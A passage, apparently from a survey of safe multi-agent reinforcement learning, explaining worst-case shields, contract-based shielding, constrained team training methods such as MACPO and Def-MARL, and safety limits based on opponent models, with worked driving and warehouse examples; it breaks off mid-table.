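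In experiments on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, an adversary disturbed the motion at each step. RHC-UCRL kept the pole task's cost below its limit of 30. A version without constraints persistently exceeded that limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned slightly less reward. On the pendulum, the unconstrained version earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range. Neither task includes another agent with its own goals, so the results do not show how the method would perform in traffic.

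### The price of assuming the worst

A car that assumes the worst can never cross the junction, and the warehouse robot has the same problem. If the robot starts in the alcove, its shield always stops it from going beyond cell 2, even if the forklift barely moves.

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called an extreme form of this the *freezing robot problem* in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. A person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds, so in the worst case one person can block a 4-metre corridor. In a crowd, every path looks too dangerous, and the robot stops or takes unnecessary detours.

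Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions would not be enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, a dense crowd might leave no gap. People get through such crowds by making room for one another, so the two researchers proposed predicting the robot's and the people's movements jointly, assuming that everyone helps to avoid collisions. This gets the robot moving again, but makes its safety depend on people actually stepping aside.

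Stopping is not always safe either, as in the earlier example of the lorry behind the car. A car boxed in by traffic has no safe action if the surrounding drivers decide to hit it.

Some shields are more cautious than their own guarantee requires. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) compared two shields for agents that see only part of a grid and cannot communicate. Two agents moved at random on 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles. Without a shield, they collided in 72.7 percent of runs. Each shield eliminated collisions, but both agents reached their targets in 5.1 percent of runs with the more conservative shield and 92.9 percent with the other. The conservative shield often kept the agents in place, while the other adapted the permitted moves to what the agents could observe.

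The advantage shrank when the agents had less information. When three agents could see only one cell around them, all three reached their targets with the better shield in 25.6 percent of runs, and in 41.4 percent the shield failed to find an action it could guarantee was safe. Every agent in these tests had a shield, so the results do not apply to settings where other agents have no shield.

Designs that are similarly safe in the worst case can also perform very differently. Hsain and Almuhammadi found that all five of the network designs they analysed could be defended. But in simulated attacks on two designs with nearly identical safe sets, one kept an average of 22.7 percent of its machines free of infection and the other kept 80.7 percent.

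### Assuming only what is reasonable

The main response to the freezing problem is to rule out some of the others' possible actions, because the others have promised not to take them or because nobody could reasonably expect them. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the opponent this way never shrinks the safe set. If the forklift in the aisle may move only one cell per step, all 15 positions become safe and the robot can go as far as cell 4.

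*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, applies this idea to driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. RSS turns common-sense duties into formulas, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and not insisting on the right of way. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

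or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, after which it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$.

Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one behind the other. The rear car takes half a second to respond, and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 7. The rear car needs a gap of about 21 metres. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need about 35 metres.

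It can be proved mathematically that no collisions occur if all road users follow the RSS rules and the assumed limits hold, but this is not a measured accident rate. RSS also assigns responsibility, so a car that follows the rules can be in a collision without being to blame. A risk budget, by contrast, limits the car's risk regardless of blame. If the ego car has priority at the junction but the other driver yields only 90 percent of the time, crossing still exceeds the car's budget, even though the other driver would be responsible for a crash.

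### Contracts within a team

Robots in a team can make explicit promises, which each robot's shield can enforce. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. A shield that protects each agent against anything its partner might do has to forbid both from choosing 1. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can choose freely. The contract also settles which agent gives way, which the safety budgets at the junction did not.

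A contract gives each agent one rule to follow over time. Before training starts, the software checks that the rules together imply the team's safety requirement. It then looks for states in which it can permit each agent at least one action, such that every combination of permitted actions leads only to states of the same kind. If the starting state is one of them, the software certifies the contract.

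Two agents may each depend on the other's promise for their safety. The check covers all the promises together, so this reasoning is not circular. During training, a separate learning algorithm chooses among the certified contracts according to the team's reward.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated team tasks. In one task, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If a contract obliges the holders to stay, the runner can go through. Without one, the shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways altogether, because either holder might leave.

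In three of the tasks, including this one, ordinary shields for each agent could not enforce the full requirement. In the other three, contracts increased reward and brought it close to that of a shielded system with central control. Certified contracts were sometimes rare; for a line of cars, the search certified 22 of 12,001 candidates. The team did not control the front car, so certification had to cover every move it might make. A designer can therefore combine promises from teammates with worst-case protection against outsiders.

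Agents can still change their policies under a contract. The forklift can learn, change its route or drive erratically, and the robot stays safe as long as the forklift never moves more than one cell per step. In Adalat and colleagues' tests, all the agents kept learning while their shields were active. A contract addresses non-stationarity directly, but only for changes that stay within its limits.

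### When a promise fails

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the forklift is in cell 4. The robot moves left, as its shield requires, but the forklift breaks its promise by moving two cells, and they collide in cell 2. Six of the 15 positions in the aisle are safe only if the forklift keeps its promise. The robot can survive a breach if its latest move would also have been safe in the worst case and it returns to worst-case rules at once. A designer can limit the danger by letting the robot rely on the promise only when the benefit is worthwhile.

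The guarantee for contract shields holds only while every agent chooses from its permitted actions. If a holder leaves its plate after the runner has gone through, the door closes and the runner cannot get back. Adalat and colleagues enforced the contracts in their experiments, so the results do not show how often agents would break them or how much harm would follow.

Hsain and Almuhammadi explain that treating a broken promise as a failure event in the Isaacs calculation does not work as protection against breaches. An opponent that can break its promise can always force that failure, so every state becomes unsafe. Their method instead removes the forbidden moves from the calculation, and the result then gives no protection if the opponent makes one of them.

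RSS leaves some room for error because it assumes that the rear car brakes gently. In the example with a 21-metre gap, if the front car braked at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 7, the rear car would crash if it braked at only 4, but could avoid a crash by braking at 7. If the front car hit a fallen tree and stopped instantly, the rear car would need 23 metres to stop even with hard braking, so it would crash.

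Agents can also cause an accident by changing contracts at different times. In the example of two agents that must not both choose 1, one contract requires the second agent to always choose 0, and another requires the first to do so. If both agents follow the first contract and then only the second agent switches, each agent's contract allows it to choose 1. Adalat and colleagues therefore allow changes only between episodes, after all the agents have agreed on the new contract, but cars on a public road have no such break in which to agree.

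## Training agents together under safety constraints

A company that trains every agent in a system can schedule pauses between policy changes, which cars on a public road don't get. It decides when each agent learns, how much each policy may change at once, and what its software checks before the next agent adapts. Most methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the software has access to every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, sometimes with messages from the others.

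### Updating agents in turn

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends the constrained method of Achiam and colleagues from one agent to a team. In the extended method, MACPO, the agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and cost limits. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so its teammates affect that cost by changing the states it encounters.

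The theoretical version starts from a joint policy that meets every budget. In each round, it puts the agents in a random order, and each agent in turn goes through three steps:

1. It calculates how far it can change its policy without risking a teammate's budget.
2. Within that distance, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated team reward. The estimate uses the new policies of agents that have already moved and the old policies of the rest.
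3. It rejects any policy that could take its own cost over budget, after allowing for the changes its teammates have already made.

The cost check for agent $i$ is

$$C_i + L_i + \nu_i \sum_{j} D_j \;\le\; d_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the agent's cost at the start of the round and $d_i$ is its budget. $L_i$ is the estimated effect of the agent's own new policy on that cost. $D_j$ is how much agent $j$'s policy has changed this round, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ more. The sum includes every agent whose policy has changed, and the coefficient $\nu_i$ converts these changes into a worst-case increase in cost.

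Suppose two robots each have a budget of 10 and a cost of 8, and $\nu$ is 100 for both. The first robot moves by 0.005, and the estimated effect on its own cost is 0.8. Its cost can now be at most $8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 9.3$. The second robot can move by at most 0.007, since a larger move might take the first robot over 10. If the second robot moves that far, the two moves could raise its cost to 9.2, so the estimated effect of its new actions must be at most 0.8.

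Gu and colleagues prove that when the agents follow these steps exactly, the team's reward never falls and the policies stay within every budget after every round. The proof does not show that the policies settle at an equilibrium.

Exact compliance would make learning extremely slow. The coefficient $\nu$ contains the same factor, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as the earlier bound on how much an agent's cost can change. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and one action can change the expected cost by at most 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. To keep the allowance for movement below 1, the whole team's policies could move by only about 0.000025 per round. If one agent goes from choosing two actions equally often to choosing them 51 and 49 percent of the time, its policy moves eight times as far.

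The practical version of MACPO therefore takes much larger steps. It limits how much each agent's policy may change on average across states, and it drops the allowance for teammates' policy changes from the cost check. It also approximates the reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters, using neural networks to estimate both from samples. If a proposed step fails the check, the algorithm shortens it. If the agent is over budget and no permitted step exists, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. The proof does not cover these approximations, so an update can exceed a budget.

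*MAPPO-Lagrangian*, which Gu and colleagues introduced alongside MACPO, is simpler. It gives each agent the usual adjustable weight on cost. A technique called clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update, so the algorithm doesn't have to calculate a permitted step. However, it corrects a violation only after the violation appears in the measured cost.

### Why a weight on cost can fail a team

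Alatur and colleagues show that strong duality, the property that makes a weight on cost work for a single agent, can fail for a team even without an adversary. They add rewards to the earlier game, in which two agents incur a cost of 1 if both choose the second of two actions, and the expected cost must not exceed one half. Both agents receive 3 points if they choose the first action together, 4 if they choose the second together, and 2 if they choose differently.

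With a weight of 1 on cost, the score is 3 if both agents choose the first action and also 3 if both choose the second, since $4 - 1 = 3$. Any lower weight favours the second action, which exceeds the limit every time, while any higher weight favours the first, which has no cost but earns only 3 points. The delivery robot faced the same kind of choice between two routes and solved it by mixing them at random.

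A single controller could do that here too. If it tossed a coin and had both agents choose the first action on heads and the second on tails, they would average 3.5 points and exactly meet the limit. But the agents choose independently. If each tosses its own coin, they choose differently half the time and average only 2.75 points. They do best when each chooses the second action about 71 percent of the time, which earns an average of 3.09 points. No weight leads to this policy, because the combined score is always highest when both agents make the same choice with certainty. A random signal that both agents could see would solve the problem in this example.

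Even when strong duality holds, the weighted problem may give a bad policy. Alatur and colleagues change the example so that the agents receive 3 points instead of 2 when they choose differently. Independent agents can then earn 3.5 points within the limit, the same as a single controller. Yet with the correct weight, one solution has both agents always choose the second action, which reaches twice the limit. Another has both choose at random, which is safe but not an equilibrium, because either could earn more by always choosing the second action.

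Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm called CA-CMPG that avoids a single weighted problem for the whole team. It applies to *constrained Markov potential games*, in which any change in one agent's expected reward from switching policy also changes a common function by the same amount. Teams with a shared reward are one case. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agents start with a joint policy that meets the constraints.
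2. Each agent calculates its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs fixed. This is an ordinary constrained MDP, so single-agent methods work.
3. Only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy.
4. The agents repeat the process until none can gain more than a small amount.

Each switch raises the common function, which has an upper bound, so the process must stop. For two agents in a six-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it takes at most 240 rounds to reach a joint policy from which neither agent can gain more than 0.1 by switching. The joint policy stays within the safety limits after every switch. The two transmitters settled through the same turn-taking, but this proof covers a wider class of games.

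The algorithm needs a safe starting point. If the agents start outside the limits, or one of them accepts a policy slightly over a limit, the algorithm may get stuck at an unsafe joint policy that no agent can fix alone. With a single constraint, the designer can find a safe start by having the whole team minimise the constrained cost, but finding one may be computationally hard when there are several constraints.

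In a test on a 4-by-4 grid, two agents had six steps to collect rewards and reach a target, with a limit of 0.1 expected collisions. CA-CMPG found a policy under which they collided with probability 0.1. One solution of the weighted problem made them collide every time. In a second test, eight agents also started with no constraint cost and moved towards their limit. Both results meet the specified limits, but so narrowly that a small change in a teammate's policy could exceed them.

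These tests gave the agents full knowledge of how the environment works. Alatur and colleagues also analyse agents that can learn this only by acting, and must stay within the constraint as they learn. For these agents, the bound implies that halving the permitted error takes about 32 times as many samples, compared with eight times for agents that can sample any situation in a simulator. At every turn, the learning agent must also have a policy that leaves some margin below the limit.

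### Constraints at every step

The methods described so far limit average cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires every state that the team visits to be safe. Each agent has a *safety policy* for keeping the team out of danger and a *task policy* for earning reward.

Their safety calculation resembles the Isaacs equation, but it assumes the other agents follow their safety policies instead of taking the most harmful actions. In the warehouse aisle, a robot two cells from a forklift may be unable to avoid a collision if the forklift chases it, but is safe if the forklift's safety policy is to stop.

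The method alternates between improving the agents' safety policies and their task policies. It first calculates the smallest safety margin that the team will reach from each state under its current safety policies. The agents then update these policies one at a time to increase that margin, each using the latest policies of the agents that went before it. The states from which the team can stay safe forever form a *controlled invariant set*. Inside this set, each agent in turn chooses the task action with the highest expected reward among those that lead to a state from which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside it, the agents use their safety policies.

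An agent always has a permitted action inside the set. The first task policies are copies of the safety policies, which are safe together, and every later agent can keep its current action if it finds nothing better.

Updating one agent at a time also saves computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the method compares only 50 actions per state when the agents take turns. However, the agents may miss a safe solution that requires two of them to change together. Suppose two robots carrying a sheet of glass are about to hit a trolley. If both step left, they avoid it, but if only one does, they drop the glass. Neither robot can improve the outcome alone, so the method may wrongly classify the situation as having no safe solution.

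Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, a version of the constrained Nash equilibrium in which all agents share one set of joint constraints. A coordinated change by several agents might still increase the team's reward. The proof requires exact calculations and finite sets of states and actions.

Li and Azizan's algorithm for larger problems, MADAC, uses neural networks and samples instead. It reintroduces a weight on safety because the agents cannot check every action in a continuous range. They state that the convergence proof does not in general apply to MADAC.

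MADAC was tested on three simulated robots, each divided between agents in two ways. In one version, two agents each controlled three joints of a running robot. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with similar or fewer violations. But this kind of joint training can itself be unsafe, even if it produces a safer final policy. Early in training on one of the robots, MADAC broke the safety limits more than MACPO did because it quickly learned to run too fast.

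*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness of weights on cost. If the designer allows no violations, the measured cost can never be below the budget, so the weight can rise but never fall. A very large weight makes each violation change the policy greatly, which destabilises training.

Their method, Def-MARL, treats the task as minimising a cost $J(\pi)$, such as travel time, while keeping the worst violation $h(\pi)$ at or below zero. It introduces a cap $z$ on the task cost and solves

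$$\min_z z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi} \max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0$$

For a given cap, the inner problem is to find the policy that comes closest to meeting both the safety constraint and the cap. The outer problem is then to find the lowest cap that some safe policy can meet.

Suppose a group of drones has a fast plan with a task cost of 5 and a violation of 0.2, and a slow plan with a task cost of 8 and a violation of −0.1, which leaves some margin. With a cap of 6, the fast plan scores 0.2 and the slow plan scores 2, so neither meets both conditions. With a cap of 8, the slow plan scores 0 and meets both. The lowest workable cap is 8, so the drones take the slow plan. Because the cap is subtracted from the task cost, not multiplied by it, a large cap does not cause the huge policy changes that a large weight does.

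Training covers many possible caps. Zhang and colleagues prove that each agent can then work out the cap for itself during operation, so the team needs no central controller. In simulations of eight tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed as well as the most aggressive ones, using the same settings on all eight. On two tasks with real quadcopters, its safety and success rates were both 100 percent, while controllers that planned ahead with a model got stuck or behaved unsafely. However, the equation guarantees safety only for an exact solution, which a trained neural network may not reach.

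### Sharing forecasts of hazards

Teammates can also warn one another before a cost occurs. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) trains each agent to predict from its own observations whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes an entry to a shared *blackboard*. The entry includes a summary of its state, signals about its intended action and about yielding, and the predicted risk. The other agents read up to three entries from agents in similar states and consider them when choosing their actions.

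The agents learn what to write and how to respond as they train, so the designer does not need to specify which agents should give way. A small penalty for writing discourages constant messages, and the software can adjust the threshold so that agents write about 5 percent of the time. A weight on cost still enforces the safety budget.

Patel and Truong compared Co2PO with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two methods without safety constraints, MAPPO and HAPPO. The cost budget was 25 per episode. The table gives final returns and costs for three of their seven tasks, averaged over three training runs.

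| Method | Two agents moving one "cheetah" robot: return / cost | Four agents moving one "ant" robot: return / cost | Ants moving to several goals: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 3,068 / 667 | 1,486 / 342 | 1.66 / 78 |
| HAPPO, no constraint | 2,878 / 532 | 1,966 / 445 | 8.84 / 47 |
| MACPO | 657 / 0.5 | 459 / 1.5 | −0.12 / 76 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,882 / 1.1 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1.93 / 56 |
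| Co2PO | 2,018 / 15.2 | 1,308 / 11.3 | 2.59 / 79 |

On the four tasks of moving a single robot, Co2PO's best return at a checkpoint within the safety budget was about 7 percent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Co2PO may have gained partly by using more of the budget, since its final policies used between 35 and 61 percent of it, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's used less than a tenth. The shared information also seems to matter. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard, Co2PO's best return within the budget fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on the cheetah task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on the ant task, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374.

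The forecasts need direct training. Without it, the best return within the budget on the same ant task fell to 566, and the final cost rose to 28.2, above the budget. Agents that wrote messages at every step got lower returns than those that wrote only when they predicted danger.

Co2PO's average final costs met the budget on the four single-robot tasks, but between 29 and 45 percent of its evaluation episodes exceeded it, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Many of these violations may have come early in training, when Co2PO's average cost peaked at more than five times the budget. Patel and Truong accept this in exchange for faster learning, which is reasonable when training in a simulator but not on a road.

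No method met the budget on the two harder tasks with several goals. On the one shown in the table, HAPPO had the highest return and the lowest cost, even though its training did not account for safety. A constraint in the training objective therefore does not guarantee a safer policy when the agents have not learned the task well.

### Partners from outside the team

Joint training works because the designer controls how every agent changes. The resulting safety guarantees apply to those agents' policies and can fail if one of the agents interacts with a different partner.

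In the second version of Alatur and colleagues' example, one team learns policies under which its first agent always chooses the second action and its second agent does so half the time. Another team learns the reverse. Both teams earn the best possible 3.5 points, exactly meet the cost limit of one half, and are at a constrained equilibrium. If the first team's first agent is paired with the other team's second agent, both always choose the second action. The cost is then 1, twice the limit, although neither agent has changed its policy and each was safe with its original partner.

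Guarantees that hold at every step have the same problem. A state in MADAC's controlled invariant set is safe because every agent has a safety policy that works with the others'. If a forklift from another company joins the warehouse, the robot can no longer rely on the forklift to stop. A Co2PO agent has a similar problem with a human driver, who writes nothing on the blackboard. The test without a blackboard does not show what would happen with such a driver, because the agents in that test had trained without a blackboard from the start.

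Research on teams without safety constraints suggests that unfamiliar partners can be a serious problem. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied agents that play the cooperative card game Hanabi. Some agents played almost perfectly with their training partners but very badly with agents from separate runs of the same training algorithm. Agents from separate runs played much better together when the training method discouraged arbitrary conventions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a cooking game. Agents trained with copies of themselves did worse with people than agents trained with a model of human play. Both studies measured task scores, so they do not show how often an unfamiliar partner would cause a safety failure.

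A direct test would be to train several teams separately, exchange their members and record each agent's safety costs. The evaluations of MADAC and Co2PO did not do this. The test should include partners that follow different conventions, because many partners with the same conventions would reveal little more than one.

A team can also become unsafe when some of its agents observe their surroundings incorrectly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested four methods for training agents together, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in simulations of movement, object handling and driving. It found that small disturbances to some agents' observations could raise the team's safety cost while its task reward stayed normal or even increased. An operator who watched only the reward could therefore miss the danger.

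An attacker with full access to the agents' policies created the disturbances, so the results, like those for adversarial policies in games, do not show how often such failures would happen by accident. They also concern false observations rather than unfamiliar partners, but in both cases an agent has to respond to teammates that no longer behave as they did in training. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the safety cost that the agents predict with the actual cost, which could reveal a problem even when the task seems to be going well.

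## Safety limits based on beliefs about the other agent

An ego agent can watch a stranger and predict what it will do next, even if the two have never trained together or agreed on a contract. An *opponent model* is an estimate of another agent's policy, type or next actions. With such a model, the ego agent can take actions that a worst-case shield would forbid, such as crossing in front of a driver who has clearly begun to stop, but a wrong estimate can cause an accident.

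### Blocking actions by their forecast risk

The simplest method forecasts the opponents' actions, calculates how likely each of the ego agent's options is to lead to failure within the next $k$ steps, and blocks those that are too risky. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) applies this method to agents that move along corridors and choose a direction at each crossing. The designer supplies a behaviour model for each opponent that gives the probability of every route it might take from a crossing. The shield averages the risk over all these routes, whereas a worst-case shield would assume the most dangerous one. It also assumes that the ego agent will act as safely as it can after its next choice.

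Suppose a warehouse robot can turn left or right at a crossing. According to the behaviour model, a forklift will take the left corridor with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. If both vehicles enter the same corridor, they collide within ten steps with probability 0.3. Turning left therefore has a risk of 0.27 and turning right a risk of 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the left turn. If the forklift's driver starts using each corridor half the time, both turns have a risk of 0.15. A shield that uses the old model would still allow the right turn, because it would calculate the risk as 0.03.

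With a correct model, the shield would calculate a risk above its threshold for both turns and fall back on the safest action, as the pre-shield described earlier does. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a relative threshold, which permits an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk available. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may take any action with up to twice the lowest risk. This rule always permits at least one action, but it does not cap the risk. It would permit both turns when each has a risk of 0.15, although it would have blocked a turn with a risk of 0.07 when the other turn's risk was 0.03.

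The robot can do these calculations while it drives down a corridor towards the next crossing. If the forklift commits to a route in the meantime, the shield can recalculate without that uncertainty. The calculation time grows exponentially with $k$. In the researchers' test game, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, while looking nearly 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average.

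Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring crossings, because an agent with a one-step filter can get trapped in dead ends. But over a very long horizon, the probability of some failure often approaches 1 and errors in the behaviour model add up, so the forecast stops being useful for choosing between actions.

The test game was a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake towards apples and loses by running into a snake's body. A simple learning agent with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead never lost a training game to a collision. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

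The shield also affected what agents learned. Könighofer and colleagues trained a second kind of agent, with a neural network and a reward for cutting off the other snake. After training under a strict shield, it won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield and 698 without it. An agent trained without a shield won 913 games with one and 870 without. The shielded agent had never experienced the bad results of the actions its shield blocked, so it had little reason to avoid them. Penalising it for each blocked action raised its wins without the shield, but only to 776. An agent trained this way may therefore be poorly prepared to avoid danger itself if an opponent's behaviour changes and the shield's forecasts become wrong.

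### Masks based on predicted positions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) applies a similar idea to a car turning left at a junction. The car can wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. For each acceleration, the software predicts where the car and every other vehicle will be until the turn is complete, assuming the other vehicles keep their current speed. It surrounds each predicted position with a region that grows with time to allow for six standard deviations of error. If the car's region overlaps another vehicle's at any moment, the software prevents the learning agent from choosing that acceleration.

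Each agent trained on 20,000 simulated turns, and the researchers recorded no collisions. The mask still allowed the agents to learn different driving styles. One learned to keep its distance from other vehicles, and another to avoid making them brake.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this record. By Chebyshev's inequality, a vehicle strays more than $n$ standard deviations from its predicted path with probability at most $1/n^2$, whatever the distribution of errors. For six standard deviations, this bound is 2.8 percent. Isele and colleagues halve the bound because only errors in one direction are dangerous, which is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely. Even with the halved bound, a region would have to extend nearly 16 standard deviations to meet the earlier junction's budget of 0.002. The simulated drivers all followed one standard driving model with random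 imperfections, so the clean record does not show what would happen if drivers changed their behaviour.

Isele and colleagues point out that drivers normally try to avoid a crash, and calculate how much this helps. In their example, the standard deviation of a vehicle's position is 5 metres. The driver's control contributes 4 metres and random noise 3 metres, which combine to 5 because their squares add. The region extends 15 metres, and by the halved Chebyshev bound the vehicle leaves it on the dangerous side with probability at most 5.6 percent. If the driver moves 8 metres away from the car, noise would have to push the vehicle 23 metres the other way to take it out of the region on that side, and the bound falls to 0.9 percent. But if the driver moved 8 metres closer, noise would only have to add 7 metres, and the bound would rise to 9 percent. The same record of past errors can therefore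 correspond to very different risks, depending on how the driver responds. The method assumes that drivers are not adversarial.

Even an opponent with a fixed policy can be hard to forecast. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) predicted the next five moves of trained agents in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. One agent, MuZero, plans by simulating possible futures. A predictor given only the current position and move got all five of MuZero's next moves right 40 percent of the time, which rose to 87 percent when it was also given MuZero's plan. A car cannot normally read another driver's plan, so it would have to rely on the less accurate kind of prediction. That might be good enough for a shield, which needs to know only how likely the dangerous moves are.

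### Learning the opponent's type

A shield with a fixed forecast ignores how much the ego agent can learn during an encounter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, give the ego agent a list of possible *types* of opponent, such as "pedestrian" and "Segway rider", and a set of actions that each type might take. The ego agent's *belief* assigns a probability to each type. Every time the opponent acts, the ego agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

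$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(b \mid x, \theta)\,\mu_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(b \mid x, \theta')\,\mu_t(\theta')}$$

Here $\mu_t(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$ at time $t$, and $P(b \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that an opponent of that type takes action $b$ in state $x$. The rule multiplies each type's probability by the probability that an opponent of that type would take the observed action, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

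Suppose the ego car is rolling towards the junction and the other driver is either careful or hurried. At each step, the two types of driver act as follows.

| Type of driver | Brakes | Holds speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The car starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type, and the driver brakes. Multiplying each type's probability by its chance of braking gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for careful and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for hurried. These add up to 0.5, so the probability that the driver is hurried falls to $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If the driver brakes again, it falls to 0.059.

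The method sets aside any type whose probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and protects the ego agent only against the actions of the remaining types. If $B_\theta(x)$ is the set of actions open to type $\theta$, the actions that still count are

$$\hat{B}(x, \mu) = \bigcup_{\theta:\;\mu(\theta) \ge \epsilon} B_\theta(x)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the car stops considering the hurried type after the driver brakes a second time. It then has to allow for the driver braking or holding speed, but not accelerating.

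This is safe only if the driver's next action always belongs to some type that the car still considers likely enough. Hu and colleagues call this the *inference hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the driver may be physically able to accelerate, but a driver who is about to do so will already have given the car enough evidence to guard against the hurried type. The designer chooses $\epsilon$ according to how reliable the car's inference is. At $\epsilon = 0$ the car never sets any type aside, so it protects itself against all of them.

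The car can have to consider a type again after excluding it. If the driver now holds speed, the product is $0.059 \times 0.5 = 0.029$ for the hurried type and $0.941 \times 0.2 = 0.188$ for the careful type. The probability that the driver is hurried rises to 0.135, so the car has to allow for acceleration again.

Under the inference hypothesis, a driver who has braked twice must hold speed for at least one step before accelerating, and the car can plan for this warning in advance. It can keep rolling for one more step if it could still stop in time after seeing the driver hold speed. A worst-case shield might make the car brake immediately, while a planner that permanently ruled out the hurried type might let it roll too far.

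Hu and colleagues find the safe states by solving the Isaacs equation over both physical state and belief, with the opponent choosing only from $\hat{B}(x,\mu)$. The same positions and speeds can then be safe after the driver has braked twice but unsafe when the car has just met the driver. Their version also requires the ego agent to reach a target. If the inference hypothesis holds and the solution is exact, an ego agent that starts in the safe set can always reach its target without a failure.

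### An opponent that hides its type

Because the belief is part of the state, the worst-case opponent considers how each action will change the belief. Braking once cuts the odds that the driver is hurried to a quarter, while holding speed for one step multiplies them by 2.5. A hurried driver who brakes in two of every five steps and holds speed in the other three leaves the odds almost unchanged, so the car has to keep allowing for both types as the two vehicles get closer. This uncertainty helps an opponent that wants a collision, because it keeps more of the opponent's actions available for later.

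Hu and colleagues trained such an opponent in a simulation of a person crossing a road. The person switched between moving like a pedestrian and like a Segway rider to hide which one they were. The car turned left, which drew the person into a movement that showed they were a pedestrian. The car could not have learned this by waiting and watching. Because pedestrians cannot reverse direction as fast as Segway riders, the car could then safely turn right and pass in front.

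An opponent can also exploit a neural network that predicts movement. In another simulation, the ego car's belief came from a network that forecast 64 possible trajectories for an oncoming car. Hu and colleagues found that small departures from the expected movement could quickly and dramatically change these forecasts. Their adversary shifted the forecasts this way to intercept the ego car. The car collided when its controller only replanned after each forecast, because that controller did not allow for the next forecast being different. The belief-space policy got through safely, but the simulation covered only one junction.

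### How well the method worked

The main test used a simplified road crossing in which the opponent was a pedestrian or a Segway rider moving along a fixed line. This made the problem small enough to solve accurately without neural networks. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 random trials and compared four policies:

- One planned only for the most likely type.
- The contingency policy planned for every type above the threshold and ignored the rest.
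- The worst-case policy always planned for both types.
- The belief-space policy allowed for future changes in belief.

The threshold was 0.2, but in a second set of trials the opponent broke the inference hypothesis by taking actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05.

| Policy | Failures, opponent as modelled | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
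| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

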